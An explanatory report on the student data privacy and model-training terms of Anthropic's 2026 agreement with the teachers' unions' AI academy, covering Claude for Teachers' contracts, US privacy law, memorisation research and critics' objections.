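# Student data privacy and model-training terms in the AFT–Anthropic schools agreement

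## The parties, the product and the ways an AI company can use school data

In November 2026 two American teachers' unions announced that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had signed a binding agreement on how it handles school data. The agreement bars Anthropic from training its models on data from the school accounts it covers, except for safety and security work. It is Anthropic's signed copy of the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools (the Standard), a ten-principle memorandum that Microsoft had signed two months earlier. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reported that the terms took effect on 10 November. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Anthropic Sign Binding AI Safety and Privacy Agreement* (2026), they are enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools" (kindergarten through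 the end of high school).

Anthropic's contract is with the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), not with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) or its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), according to the Academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The Academy is a training centre in New York City where teachers show other teachers how to use AI. Anthropic founded it together with the two unions, Microsoft and OpenAI. The AFT has 1.875 million members and the UFT has 200,000, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026).

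Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, a program that responds to text with text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. In July 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free version for American K-12 educators, with a check that users are educators. Anthropic's help page *Claude for Teachers* states that students cannot have accounts, so information about a pupil reaches the product because an adult at the school enters it.

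### One class roster, five uses

Suppose a fifth-grade teacher uploads a spreadsheet of her 26 pupils' names and latest reading scores to Claude and asks it to sort them into four reading groups. Suppose also that her district has approved this, since Anthropic tells teachers without such approval to leave out identifiable student information.

Anthropic has to use the teacher's file to answer her request. The product sends the names and scores to Anthropic's servers, where the model processes them with her request and returns the reading groups. Processing them does not change the model. The teacher asked for this use, and the product could not work under a rule that prohibited it.

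Anthropic can also store the conversation, which lets her come back next week and move a pupil to another group. Storage is optional, and some services run on "zero data retention", which the Standard defines as keeping no prompts or responses beyond the session needed to deliver the service. Others save notes about a user between sessions, so a pupil's score could be kept after the chat it came from has ended. A stored roster can leak, and a company that still has it can later find another use for it.

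Software also scans what people type and upload for signs of abuse or danger. The copy of the Standard that Microsoft signed, also published as the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), lists signs including self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of violence and bullying. A column of reading scores should not be flagged, but the software still has to process it to check. Scanning can also lead to data being stored for longer. In its service-specific terms, Anthropic reserves the right to retain and review what customers send to certain designated models, even if the customer had a zero-retention arrangement.

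Usage statistics record, for example, that someone in the district uploaded a spreadsheet at 4 p.m., that the first attempt failed and that the answer took six seconds. Once a company has removed anything that could reasonably link such facts to a student or teacher, the Standard classes them as Telemetry Data. The company may use this data for debugging, capacity planning and product improvements, but not for training generative models. It is unclear how much protection removing those links provides. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, describes how an AI tool might identify a child by connecting a note on dyslexia, the pupil's essay about a family holiday in Maine and another teacher's letter about a divorce. She adds that no research has tested this on student data. Her examples also come from the text of uploads, and timings and error counts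 contain much less information that could identify someone.

Finally, the company could add the roster to the text it uses to train a model. This would not improve the teacher's reading groups, and she would probably never find out. Sparks points out that teachers often have no way of knowing whether their uploads go into the next model.

Scanning and training are hard to separate fully because a scanner is often a trained model too, and improving it takes examples. The Microsoft-signed copy lets a company use school data to evaluate or improve a specific safety classifier (a model that sorts content into harmful and harmless) but forbids it from carrying the benefit over to a general-purpose model. Most of the room for argument about the training ban is in this exception.

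### What training changes, and why deletion does not reverse it

A language model is at bottom a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights. To train it, a program takes a stretch of text and has the model assign a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program compares this forecast with the word that really comes next. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. In its simplest form the rule for one weight is:

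new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The program repeats this across the whole collection of text. The steps are tiny, with a peak size of 0.00002 in the experiments described below. If the roster has a line giving Dana Whitlock a score of 61, training on that line makes "61" a little more likely to follow "Dana Whitlock".

Training on the spreadsheet slightly changes billions of numbers in the model, called weights, but doesn't store a copy of the file there. Every later text changes the weights again. Deleting the spreadsheet from the company's servers stops anyone from opening it and keeps it out of the next training run, but doesn't change the weights. An engineer can't simply subtract the spreadsheet's effect afterwards, because each change depended on the values of all the weights at that moment and affected every later change.

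Even one line in a spreadsheet may matter if a model is trained on it, because models can repeat personal information that appears only once in their training text. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case. They took real email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a bankrupt company's messages, and inserted each one once into a set of Wikipedia passages. They checked that the models did not already produce these addresses, then trained the models further on the altered passages. At intervals, they gave their main model, the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2-XL, 25,000 short snippets of random web text and searched its replies for the addresses. The model reproduced some of the addresses word for word, although the snippets were unrelated to them.

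The model did not reproduce some addresses just after training on them, but did so later, after training on other text that resembled them. This delayed effect accounted for up to a third of the memorisation. When the researchers removed the later passages that shared names with the addresses, all but 10 of 177 such cases disappeared. The finding is a concern for schools because class rosters are full of common first names. A company could test a model, find no trace of pupils' data, and then see that data appear after training the model on something else.

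GPT-2-XL dates from 2019 and is very small compared with Claude, and the researchers had put many addresses in its training text. The experiment shows that a single appearance can be enough, but it doesn't estimate how often a commercial product would reveal a pupil's score. I don't find the model's age reassuring, because Borkar and colleagues saw more early memorisation in larger models and expect their results to extend to other kinds of sensitive information.

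The sure way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, describes this as computationally infeasible in most cases. Methods that adjust the finished model's weights take less computation but have had mixed success. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) recounts that Eldan and Russinovich tried in 2023 to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, and that later analysis found residual traces. Even full retraining can expose other people's data. When Borkar and colleagues retrained a model without some people's addresses, the new model output addresses belonging to others. A school that wants its pupils' data kept out of a model therefore has to settle the matter before training starts, because a right to delete files afterwards is a poor substitute.

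### The law that already applied

The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said in September 2026 that federal privacy laws "never envisioned the advent of AI". That is a fair description of the statutes, although one federal agency has since explicitly addressed AI training.

The main statute is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which protects student education records. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, it applies to educational agencies and institutions that receive federal education funds, and an AI company is neither. A school generally needs a parent's consent before it discloses identifiable information from a pupil's records. In written testimony to a House committee, Venzke counted sixteen exceptions to this requirement and called the one for "school officials" key.

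Software companies can receive student records under FERPA's "school official" exception. A contractor can count as a school official if it does a job the school would otherwise give to its own employees and the school directly controls how the contractor uses and maintains the records, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?*. Contracts must also limit the vendor to appropriate educational uses, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* explains. Sorting pupils into reading groups easily fits these conditions, but training a commercial model fits them poorly because schools don't employ people to do that. VKTR, a trade publication, lists model improvement with student data among the practices that often go beyond what the exception can justify. This is an interpretation, however, because the conditions do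 not mention training. FERPA also protects only information that allows someone to infer who the student is, so a company could argue that the law does not restrict its use of a roster without names.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, does bind companies. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before its online service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed to children or the company knows the user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the detailed requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. In its explanation of the new rule, the commission said that a company must get separate parental consent to give a child's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial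 intelligence technologies", because the service can run without sharing the information for that purpose.

This is of limited help with the roster. The commission was writing about companies that pass data to others, and a company that trains its own model on data it collected has to meet only the general duties of notice and consent. The rule also covers only information collected online from children under 13, whereas the roster came from their teacher. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed provisions specifically for schools in 2024, including one on when a school's authorisation could replace a parent's consent, but held them back to avoid a conflict with changes that the Department of Education was planning to the FERPA regulations.

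New York, where the UFT's members work, comes closest to prohibiting training outright. Its Education Law 2-d forbids the sale or release of a student's identifiable information for commercial purposes. *Commercial and Marketing*, a memorandum DeCandia (2023) wrote as the state education department's chief privacy officer, quotes regulations that define those purposes to include using student data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". Districts must write the prohibition into their contracts. The New York State Education Department (2025) also applies it to subcontractors.

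Training Claude on a New York roster looks very much like developing a product. A lawyer for the company might still argue that the words "to students" exclude this training, because Claude for Teachers is for teachers and Claude itself is for everybody. DeCandia's memorandum does not mention AI, so it does not settle the point. Her guidance also limits the law to information derived from students' education records, which would leave out a teacher's own lesson plans.

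### Controllers and processors

Contracts deal with much of this by giving each side a role. A controller decides what personal data is for, and a processor handles the data for the controller, following its instructions. In Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), the DPA that comes with Claude for Teachers, the controller is the customer, which may be a district or a single teacher, and Anthropic is the processor. Anthropic may process personal data only to provide or maintain the service, including security and debugging, unless a law requires more. A processor is not supposed to have its own purposes for the data, and training a model for Anthropic's future use would be such a purpose. Anthropic also rules out this training separately in its K-12 Terms, which customers accept when they sign up.

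In the DPA, the customer also acknowledges that Anthropic acts as a school official under FERPA and that Anthropic's handling of student data is under the customer's direct control. A large district with administrators and lawyers may well have that control. One teacher with a free account can delete her chats and could, in theory, audit Anthropic at her own expense, but it is hard to see her as directing the company in practice.

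A company's role also determines who must get parental consent. Under the Microsoft-signed copy of the Standard, a company acting as controller must get any consent that COPPA requires for children under 13. If the company is a processor, the school must either get that consent or choose which of the company's products to switch off.

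## How the unions came to want binding terms, July 2025 to May 2026

Anthropic was helping the AFT and the UFT pay for teacher training well before the privacy agreement of November 2026. The two unions launched the Academy on 8 July 2025 at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to spend over five years. They hoped to train 400,000 educators in that time, about a tenth of the country's teachers. Those educators would reach more than 7.2 million students, according to the AFT's announcement.

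Microsoft and OpenAI provided most of the money. Gecker (2025), in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*, put Microsoft's share at $12.5 million and OpenAI's at $10 million, of which $2 million was technical help. Anthropic offered $500,000, about 2% of the total. The fund comes to less than $60 for each teacher the Academy hoped to train, a low price for a company that sells software to schools to reach a tenth of the profession.

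### The charge that the companies were buying access

The unions had asked for the money. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, told Gecker. She first discussed a partnership with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023. She later approached OpenAI because she wanted teachers to be able to use any company's tools in the training sessions. Roy Bahat, an AFT member who runs Bloomberg's venture capital arm, came up with the idea of an academy and joined its board.

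Critics asked what the companies would get in return. In Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025), Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University's business school, asked, "Who's training who?" She meant that teachers who explain how they would use a product give its maker valuable information for free. Trevor Griffey, who teaches labour studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that companies could use such deals to market AI tools to students. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney went further in *An Uncomfortable Union*, arguing that nobody can use AI ethically because companies build the models on plagiarised work.

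Day and Griffey could find the companies' motives in public statements. Gerry Petrella, a Microsoft manager, told reporters that companies would improve their products with teachers' feedback, and the AFT promised "feedback cycles" for the same purpose in its announcement. In *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025), OpenAI offered the Academy's teachers and course developers priority access to its technology and credits for building classroom tools on it.

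Weingarten replied that schools needed help and nobody else was offering it. In an email to members on launch day, published by the AFT, she acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about technology companies in education but argued that AI was already in schools and that teachers should shape its use before someone else imposed it on them. She could also point to the agreement's terms, under which educators design and lead the training and the union owns the course materials. The larger National Education Association set similar terms when it took $325,000 from Microsoft for its own AI courses.

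There is some evidence that the companies did not control the lessons. At an AFT workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, Gecker watched about 50 teachers try ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and two tools made for schools. Google did not fund the Academy, and Gecker's list did not include Claude, although its maker, Anthropic, was a funder. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" to stay out of the curriculum, though she had an interest in saying so.

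This is a better response to the charge of control than to Day's argument. A teacher who gets used to ChatGPT at a union workshop is a likely customer for OpenAI, no matter who wrote the lesson. A privacy contract would not change that either. It can stop a company from using the files a teacher uploads, but it does little about a teacher who tells a developer in conversation which features she would like.

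### Why a contract

In her launch-day email, Weingarten said the AFT was "demanding privacy, transparency and real protections", and a month later she explained at a conference in Las Vegas why it was asking companies for them. She did not expect any federal rules on AI in schools. The AFT had just fought a proposal in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years, and she thought regulation would now come "state by state". According to Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025), the union had therefore gone directly to selected companies to work out baseline rules, such as data privacy agreements.

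At that point, she worried that teachers might "trip inadvertently" and put data somewhere from which it could reach "Elon Musk's DOGE machine". DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which had sought access to large government databases. The route she imagined was speculative, but an accident was easy to picture, and a teacher at the San Antonio workshop described something close to it. She uses AI to make illustrated storybooks with characters named after her students. First names in a story are much less sensitive than a file of reading scores, but a teacher who finds the tool this useful has reason to give it more student data.

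Education Week (2025) reported that 68 businesses and nonprofit organisations, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary White House pledge to support the teaching of AI skills. Schools cannot enforce a pledge of that kind. In the AFT's later announcement of the Microsoft agreement, Weingarten called anything short of legally enforceable provisions "simply a wish list". The text Microsoft signed, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *NAfAI School AI Privacy Standards* (2026), similarly states that "a privacy agreement without teeth is not a privacy agreement".

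Unions are also used to negotiating terms that they can hold an employer to, and AI was already becoming part of those negotiations. In *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026), Weingarten predicted that AI would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year. The AFT's affiliate in St. Paul, Minnesota, had recently added language on AI to a labour contract.

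The unions spoke for children as well as for their members. Weingarten said in Las Vegas that teachers act *in loco parentis*, in the place of parents, and that parents were asking them questions. The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, described a parent with two jobs who sees a teacher using AI and asks, "What's happening with my student's data?" *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Mulgrew then asked what happens if the teacher cannot give an assurance. A teacher can only pass on an assurance that the company has given her, and a contract is more dependable than a web page the company can rewrite.

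A leak can also do a child lasting harm. Unlike a card number, a diagnosis or disciplinary record can't be cancelled once strangers have copied it, and the child may not learn of the leak until years later. Compensation doesn't remove the copies, which is a reason to limit what a company may collect and keep. More generally, the preamble to the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) rejects schools as "a source for data collection or experiments".

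The same preamble adds that "teachers are not beta testers". The unions were also concerned about their members' own work. A good lesson plan can take years of revision, and a company that trains a model on it can sell the result back to the teacher's school. Weingarten wanted Congress to update intellectual property law to protect work by humans, and she wanted employers to protect their workers' intellectual property when they buy AI. In AFT research that Fortune reported, 85% of teachers wanted more control over how technology enters the classroom, but this broad finding did not measure how many of them had thought about model training.

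### How large the legal gap was

The AFT announced the Microsoft agreement as a response to the absence of "any meaningful federal and state rules" on AI in schools. That is close to true of federal rules written specifically for AI in schools, but FERPA, COPPA and New York's Education Law 2-d already limited what companies could do with pupils' data. The Standard requires companies to follow these laws, as well as the federal law on the education of children with disabilities.

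Press accounts sometimes overstated the gap. Gioino writes that COPPA does not address how companies train AI models, which is true of the statute, but the Federal Trade Commission addressed one form of training when it updated its rule in 2025. She also mentions the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate in 2024 and has stalled since its sponsors reintroduced it. The bill would give platforms a duty of care towards the minors who use them, but it probably would not have helped with a spreadsheet that a teacher uploads to her own account.

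The law did leave narrower gaps, such as class rosters without names and teachers' own lesson plans. Enforcement was also weak. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals cannot sue under FERPA, so a parent who thinks a school has violated it can only complain to the Department of Education. A contract can cover both kinds of material and give a school its own claim against the company.

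Each district could in principle have negotiated such a contract itself, but few of the roughly 13,000 districts in the United States have lawyers who specialise in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* argues that most districts buy AI through procedures designed for conventional software, which rarely require them to review a product's training data. This argument, from an organisation outside the deal, is the best case for the unions' approach, because one negotiation with a large company could produce terms that a small rural district would never get by asking.

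### Whether the fear was well founded

Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed more than 2,000 public school teachers in the spring of 2025, and six in ten had used an AI tool for their work during the school year. According to OpenAI's announcement, educators who use AI save about six hours a week. Chalkbeat reports the figure more precisely as 5.9 hours among teachers who use the tools frequently, so occasional users presumably save less.

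Training had not kept up with teachers' use of AI. Nearly half of the school districts surveyed by the research organisation RAND had trained teachers to use AI by the autumn of 2024, and high-poverty districts were behind the rest. Many teachers were therefore trying out AI in districts that had never shown them what to keep out of it. That makes accidental uploads likely, though we can't tell from this how often they happened or whether any child came to harm. Teachers also told Gallup that they mostly used AI to prepare lessons, such as by making worksheets or adapting materials, so they probably uploaded their own work most often. On this evidence, the unions' concern about lesson plans was at least as well founded as their concern about pupils' records.

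Schools had a recent example of large-scale harm in the breach of PowerSchool, whose software many districts use to store student records. In December 2024, a hacker used a stolen login to enter the company's customer support portal and copied data from districts across the country. Federal prosecutors later said the breach affected more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The stolen files included home addresses and, for some people, Social Security numbers and medical information. In a January 2025 interview on Education Week's *Data Privacy* page, a cybersecurity expert described the breach, the latest of several at companies that serve schools, as close to a "worst-case scenario".

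PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the data deleted, but in May 2025, two months before the Academy's launch, school districts began to receive new extortion demands based on the same data. The case illustrates how little protection a promise of deletion offers once someone else has the data.

The PowerSchool hacker got in with a password and took files from a database, so a ban on AI training would not have stopped him. The breach is evidence for the less well-known parts of a privacy agreement, such as collecting less data, deleting it sooner and controlling who can log in. The case for a training ban rests mainly on laboratory results like those of Borkar and colleagues on models that repeat email addresses. The unions cited no comparable case of a commercial model repeating a pupil's record, and were asking for a precaution against something that is hard to undo.

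### The speech of 27 May 2026

By the following spring the AFT was asking for much more than privacy terms. In *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, a speech at the National Press Club in Washington, Weingarten (2026) set out a ten-point plan for schools. She proposed no screens from prekindergarten through second grade, even for online tests, without a compelling reason such as a child's special needs. Elementary schools would have no AI that children use themselves. Older students would use AI only under a teacher's supervision, and nobody under 16 would have access to "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships. She also proposed a tax on large technology companies, which on any ordinary reading would include some of the Academy's own funders.

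Sparks contrasted this with the previous summer, when the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with the same companies. The union's position on children's use of AI had changed sharply. In a column published by the AFT that June, Weingarten traced the change to a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, about what phones and social media do to children. She called it her "OMG moment". Haidt's argument concerns attention and mental health and has little to do with who holds a child's data. On data, the union had been asking for roughly the same thing since the Academy opened, but its view of what should happen to companies that refused had hardened.

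The speech called for a "gold standard" for safety and privacy, and for a binding agreement between schools and every company that offers AI services to teachers or students. Companies that could not meet the standard "should not be eligible" to serve schools. The AFT cannot impose these requirements because districts decide what to buy. It could try to shame a company or persuade a school board, and it could negotiate with the three companies already paying for its Academy.

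Weingarten cited a good deal of evidence for limiting screens, including test scores that fell after states expanded classroom technology, though she conceded that "correlation is not causation". She spent far less time on privacy, calling the concerns "obvious" and citing no breach or survey to support them. The press also focused on the rest of the speech. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology, AI restrictions* (2026) opened with the screen limits, the tax and the ban on AI for young children.

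In the passage on privacy, Weingarten said that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed "in principle" to the standard's main tenets, though none had signed it. She told Sparks that the companies were slow to commit because they would have to change their products. If she was right, the products teachers were using that spring did not yet meet the standard.

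## Claude for Teachers and the terms Anthropic set itself, July and August 2026

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers seven weeks after Weingarten's speech and four months before it signed the privacy agreement. The product's terms, which Anthropic wrote itself, already barred the company from training its models on what teachers typed and uploaded. These terms are the baseline for judging what the agreement added in November.

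### What the July launch offered

Any staff member of an American K-12 school or district, including aides, librarians and administrators, could apply for Claude for Teachers from 14 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers*. Applicants sign in with a school email address and send proof of their job, such as a school ID or a pay stub, to Goodstack, a company that checks eligibility for Anthropic. The check usually takes less than a day but can take three. In *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*, Reimers, who trains teachers across Texas, describes being turned down for working for an educators' association and not a school.

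Educators who passed the check got the features of a paid Claude account free for at least a year if they signed up by 30 June 2027. Anthropic later extended free access to 30 July 2028. The offer included "skills", ready-made instructions for tasks such as planning a lesson, and a link to the academic standards of all 50 states. Usage limits still applied. Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, tried the product and found that access to Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ended three days after sign-up.

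Teachers also got Claude Code and Cowork, which are agents. Instead of only answering one message at a time, an agent works through a job in several steps, opening files and using other programs as it goes. In its launch announcement, Anthropic suggested giving Claude a folder of class materials to build a picture of how the class was doing. A teacher could also schedule it to review the day's exit tickets (short questions that pupils answer at the end of a lesson) at 4 p.m. and adapt the next day's plan. Agents can greatly increase how much data a teacher shares. A teacher who pastes 26 reading scores into a chat sees every line, but a shared folder may include files the teacher hasn't checked, and a scheduled task can repeat the sharing every school day.

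The first version of the announcement encouraged teachers to use data about identifiable pupils. Maher, Smith and Zittoun (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Free “Claude for Teachers” AI Tool*, warned Connecticut school districts that the announcement's examples included class rosters, attendance records and teachers' notes. Anthropic's tutorial *Claude for Teachers in action* also told teachers, "Give it the class data you already keep". In one example, an elementary school teacher has Claude review a recording of each day's lesson. Such a recording will often include what pupils said, and removing a child's identity from it is much harder than deleting a column of names.

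### The K-12 Terms and the DPA

According to Anthropic's help page, the training ban in the K-12 Terms covers both "inputs" and "outputs", meaning what a teacher types or uploads and what Claude writes back. The ban applies to lesson plans as well as pupils' reading scores, and teachers do not have to turn it on. The unions therefore already had most of what they wanted on training for these accounts.

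Under the DPA, Anthropic is the customer's processor, and it generally may not combine the customer's personal information with personal data from other sources. If it hires another company to process the data, it has to impose similar duties on that company and remains liable for what the company does. Customers get advance notice of each new subcontractor, and those who don't object within 15 days are treated as having consented. A teacher with a free account probably would not read such a notice, though a district's lawyers might well.

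Anthropic also agreed in July not to "sell" or "share" personal data, as privacy laws define those words. Under California's law, sharing means passing personal information to another company for advertising based on what people do across different websites and apps, even if no money changes hands. The July text thus ruled out one common kind of targeted advertising without mentioning advertising. By November, Anthropic had added an explicit ban on using the data for targeted advertising, marketing or building a profile of a student, unless the customer directs it to. The talks with the AFT may have prompted this addition, but similar bans in many states' student privacy laws could just as easily explain it.

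The clause that makes Anthropic a "school official" applies more clearly to districts than to individual teachers. It begins "Where Customer is subject to FERPA", which a public school district is. A teacher who signs up alone is the customer, and FERPA does not apply to her as an individual, so the clause, read literally, has no effect. If her district has authorised her to use Claude with student records, she could argue that she accepted the terms on its behalf, but her authority would come from the district's decision, not from Anthropic's terms.

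### What happens when a teacher rates a reply

The K-12 Terms also let Anthropic use feedback that customers give it. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one of Claude's replies, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it, according to the commercial version of its article *Is my data used for model training?* It first removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive are not included unless someone has copied their contents into the chat.

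That page does not mention school accounts, but it covers the commercial plans that Claude for Teachers runs on. Individual teachers have a free version of the Team plan, and districts have an Enterprise plan. The buttons therefore probably work the same way for teachers.

Suppose the fifth-grade teacher with the roster presses thumbs-down because Claude put a pupil in the wrong reading group. Her conversation contains 26 names and scores, which stay in the text after her user ID is removed. Whether Anthropic may train on it depends on which of its statements prevails. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised, "We never train our models on your Claude for Teacher conversations", with no exception for rated ones. The feedback page, written for commercial customers in general, permits training on rated conversations.

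The DPA is the better guide for personal information, because it overrides the K-12 Terms where they conflict. It allows Anthropic to use personal information only to provide or maintain the service, and only on the customer's instructions. Anthropic could argue that the feedback clause is an instruction, since the DPA counts the terms among the customer's instructions, but that would satisfy only the second condition. Training a future model is not needed to provide or maintain the service, so the DPA should prevent Anthropic from training on the rated roster.

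A rated conversation about a lesson on fractions has less protection, because these conditions apply only to personal information. The teacher would have to rely on the K-12 Terms' ban on training. She would have a good argument, but Anthropic could reply that the same terms let it use feedback.

Schools can avoid the problem by turning the feedback buttons off. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that an account's owner can do this for all members with the "Rate chats" setting, and a district administrator has that option. Anthropic has removed several owner functions from individual teacher accounts, but its list of them does not mention this setting, so individual teachers may still have it. A teacher who doesn't would have to avoid using the buttons.

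Customers can also choose to give up the protection. In the service-specific terms included in the K-12 Terms, Anthropic describes a "Development Partner Mode", which lets it train models on the data a customer submits. The mode is off unless the customer turns it on. If Anthropic makes it available to school accounts, an administrator could consent to training on the work of every teacher in a district.

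### The same roster in a personal account

A teacher who uploads the roster to an ordinary Free, Pro or Max account has much weaker protection. Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if users had turned training on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on them unless the user turned training off. Users still had that choice in June 2026, when Anthropic told them in a notice reproduced by Guhlin (2026) that they could control whether it trained on their chats and coding sessions.

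The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that even with the setting off, the company may use conversations it has flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safety team. With the setting on, users can keep a chat out of general model improvement by making it "incognito". Pressing a thumbs button has the same effect as on a commercial account.

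How long Anthropic keeps the roster also depends on these choices. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted conversations from its storage systems within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified version for up to five years. It keeps rated conversations for five years. If its software flags a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. If the user later turns training off, Anthropic stops using the data for future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models.

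A teacher could easily end up under the consumer terms by accident. The K-12 terms apply only once Goodstack has verified her, and Anthropic lets applicants keep using Claude while they wait. If she uploads her students' reading groups right after applying, the consumer terms probably cover that upload. Anthropic's launch announcement limits the promise to "verified teacher accounts", but a teacher in a hurry may miss the word "verified".

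### The July criticism

Most critics objected that Anthropic was inviting teachers to share data that was not theirs to share, and did not dispute the ban on training. In *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026), Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, accused the company of bypassing the district officials who vet AI tools. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, said that under FERPA, teachers can very rarely consent to sharing student data with an outside company. She added that a company cannot declare itself FERPA-compliant, because the law governs schools.

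Leonie Haimson, co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, argued in Straight Arrow's *Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid* that FERPA generally requires the district to control the data through an enforceable contract, and that a district has no such control when a teacher signs up for an individual account. The wording of the DPA's school official clause supports her argument. A district could still authorise a teacher's account, but the launch materials did not make it clear enough that teachers needed this permission first.

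Phillips wrote in *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District* that when staff put district data into an unapproved product, the district responds as it would to a data breach. It has to find out which employees opened accounts and which pupils' records they uploaded, and it may have to notify parents. Phillips called Claude one of the best AI models available, but feared that teachers would cause such incidents while using the product exactly as Anthropic had shown them.

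Phillips also said Anthropic had made the right decision on training, but put another question first: "Should the data have been disclosed in the first place?" This was the most serious objection of the summer, because it would hold even if Anthropic kept every promise in its terms. A ban on training limits what the company does with a roster after receiving it, but doesn't give a teacher permission to send it.

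Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Langreo that teachers should always follow their district's policies and that a version for districts was coming. The company also told Straight Arrow that it relied on teachers to leave out identifying details. Cassie Creswell of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy replied that this was unfair to teachers, since it takes very little information to re-identify someone. The amount needed depends on who sees it. In a class of 26, a colleague may be able to identify a pupil from a reading level and the month the pupil joined, but a stranger would learn much less from those details.

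Riley made a similar complaint in Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?*. He objected that the quiz for the AI course Anthropic offered with the product made individual teachers, rather than their districts, responsible for complying with FERPA. He also speculated that Anthropic might want the rosters because AI companies are "addicted to datasets". He gave no evidence for this, and training on the rosters would have broken the K-12 Terms.

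Martina Meijer, an elementary school teacher in Brooklyn, told Straight Arrow, "We're training their models for free." The terms contradict her about conversations in verified accounts, though it is uncertain whether this holds for rated conversations. Her claim had more support when applied to teachers' expertise more broadly, as Kathleen Day's had when the Academy opened, because Anthropic had refined its lesson-planning skills with feedback from classroom teachers.

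The staff documents also drew complaints. Phillips could not see why teachers should send a pay stub or a government ID to another company when districts already have login systems that identify their employees. Reimers wanted teachers to know how long the company would keep the documents before deleting them. Anthropic had good reason to check who was applying, because the product is for adults who work in schools. But pay stubs are sensitive, and Anthropic's offer to districts soon showed that there was a safer way to run the check.

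### What changed in August

Anthropic revised its launch announcement twice. On 21 July it added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product. On 28 August it rewrote the examples so that the test results, exit tickets and notes in them were de-identified, and said that using identifiable student information "requires authorization from the school or district". Sparks cited the August change as a sign that AI companies are sometimes unsure what data their own tools might collect. The change was also an admission that the critics had a point, since for six weeks the announcement had shown teachers a use of student data that few of them could approve on their own.

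The version for districts came out the same day. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) offered a free year of the Enterprise plan to schools and districts that signed up by 30 June 2027, and the later extension to July 2028 covers them too. An authorised administrator accepts the K-12 Terms and DPA once for all staff. Public schools also accept Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), which adapts the terms to their state's law. The district is now the customer, which largely answers Haimson's objection.

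It also deals with most of the complaint about staff documents. The administrator still has to prove their role, but teachers join with their district login, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district*. Administrators decide which features and models staff can use, and connections to outside tools stay off until an administrator allows them. Administrators can also take over accounts teachers have already opened with a district email address. Those teachers then have 30 days to move their work across or start afresh. If they do neither, Anthropic deletes the account and its data.

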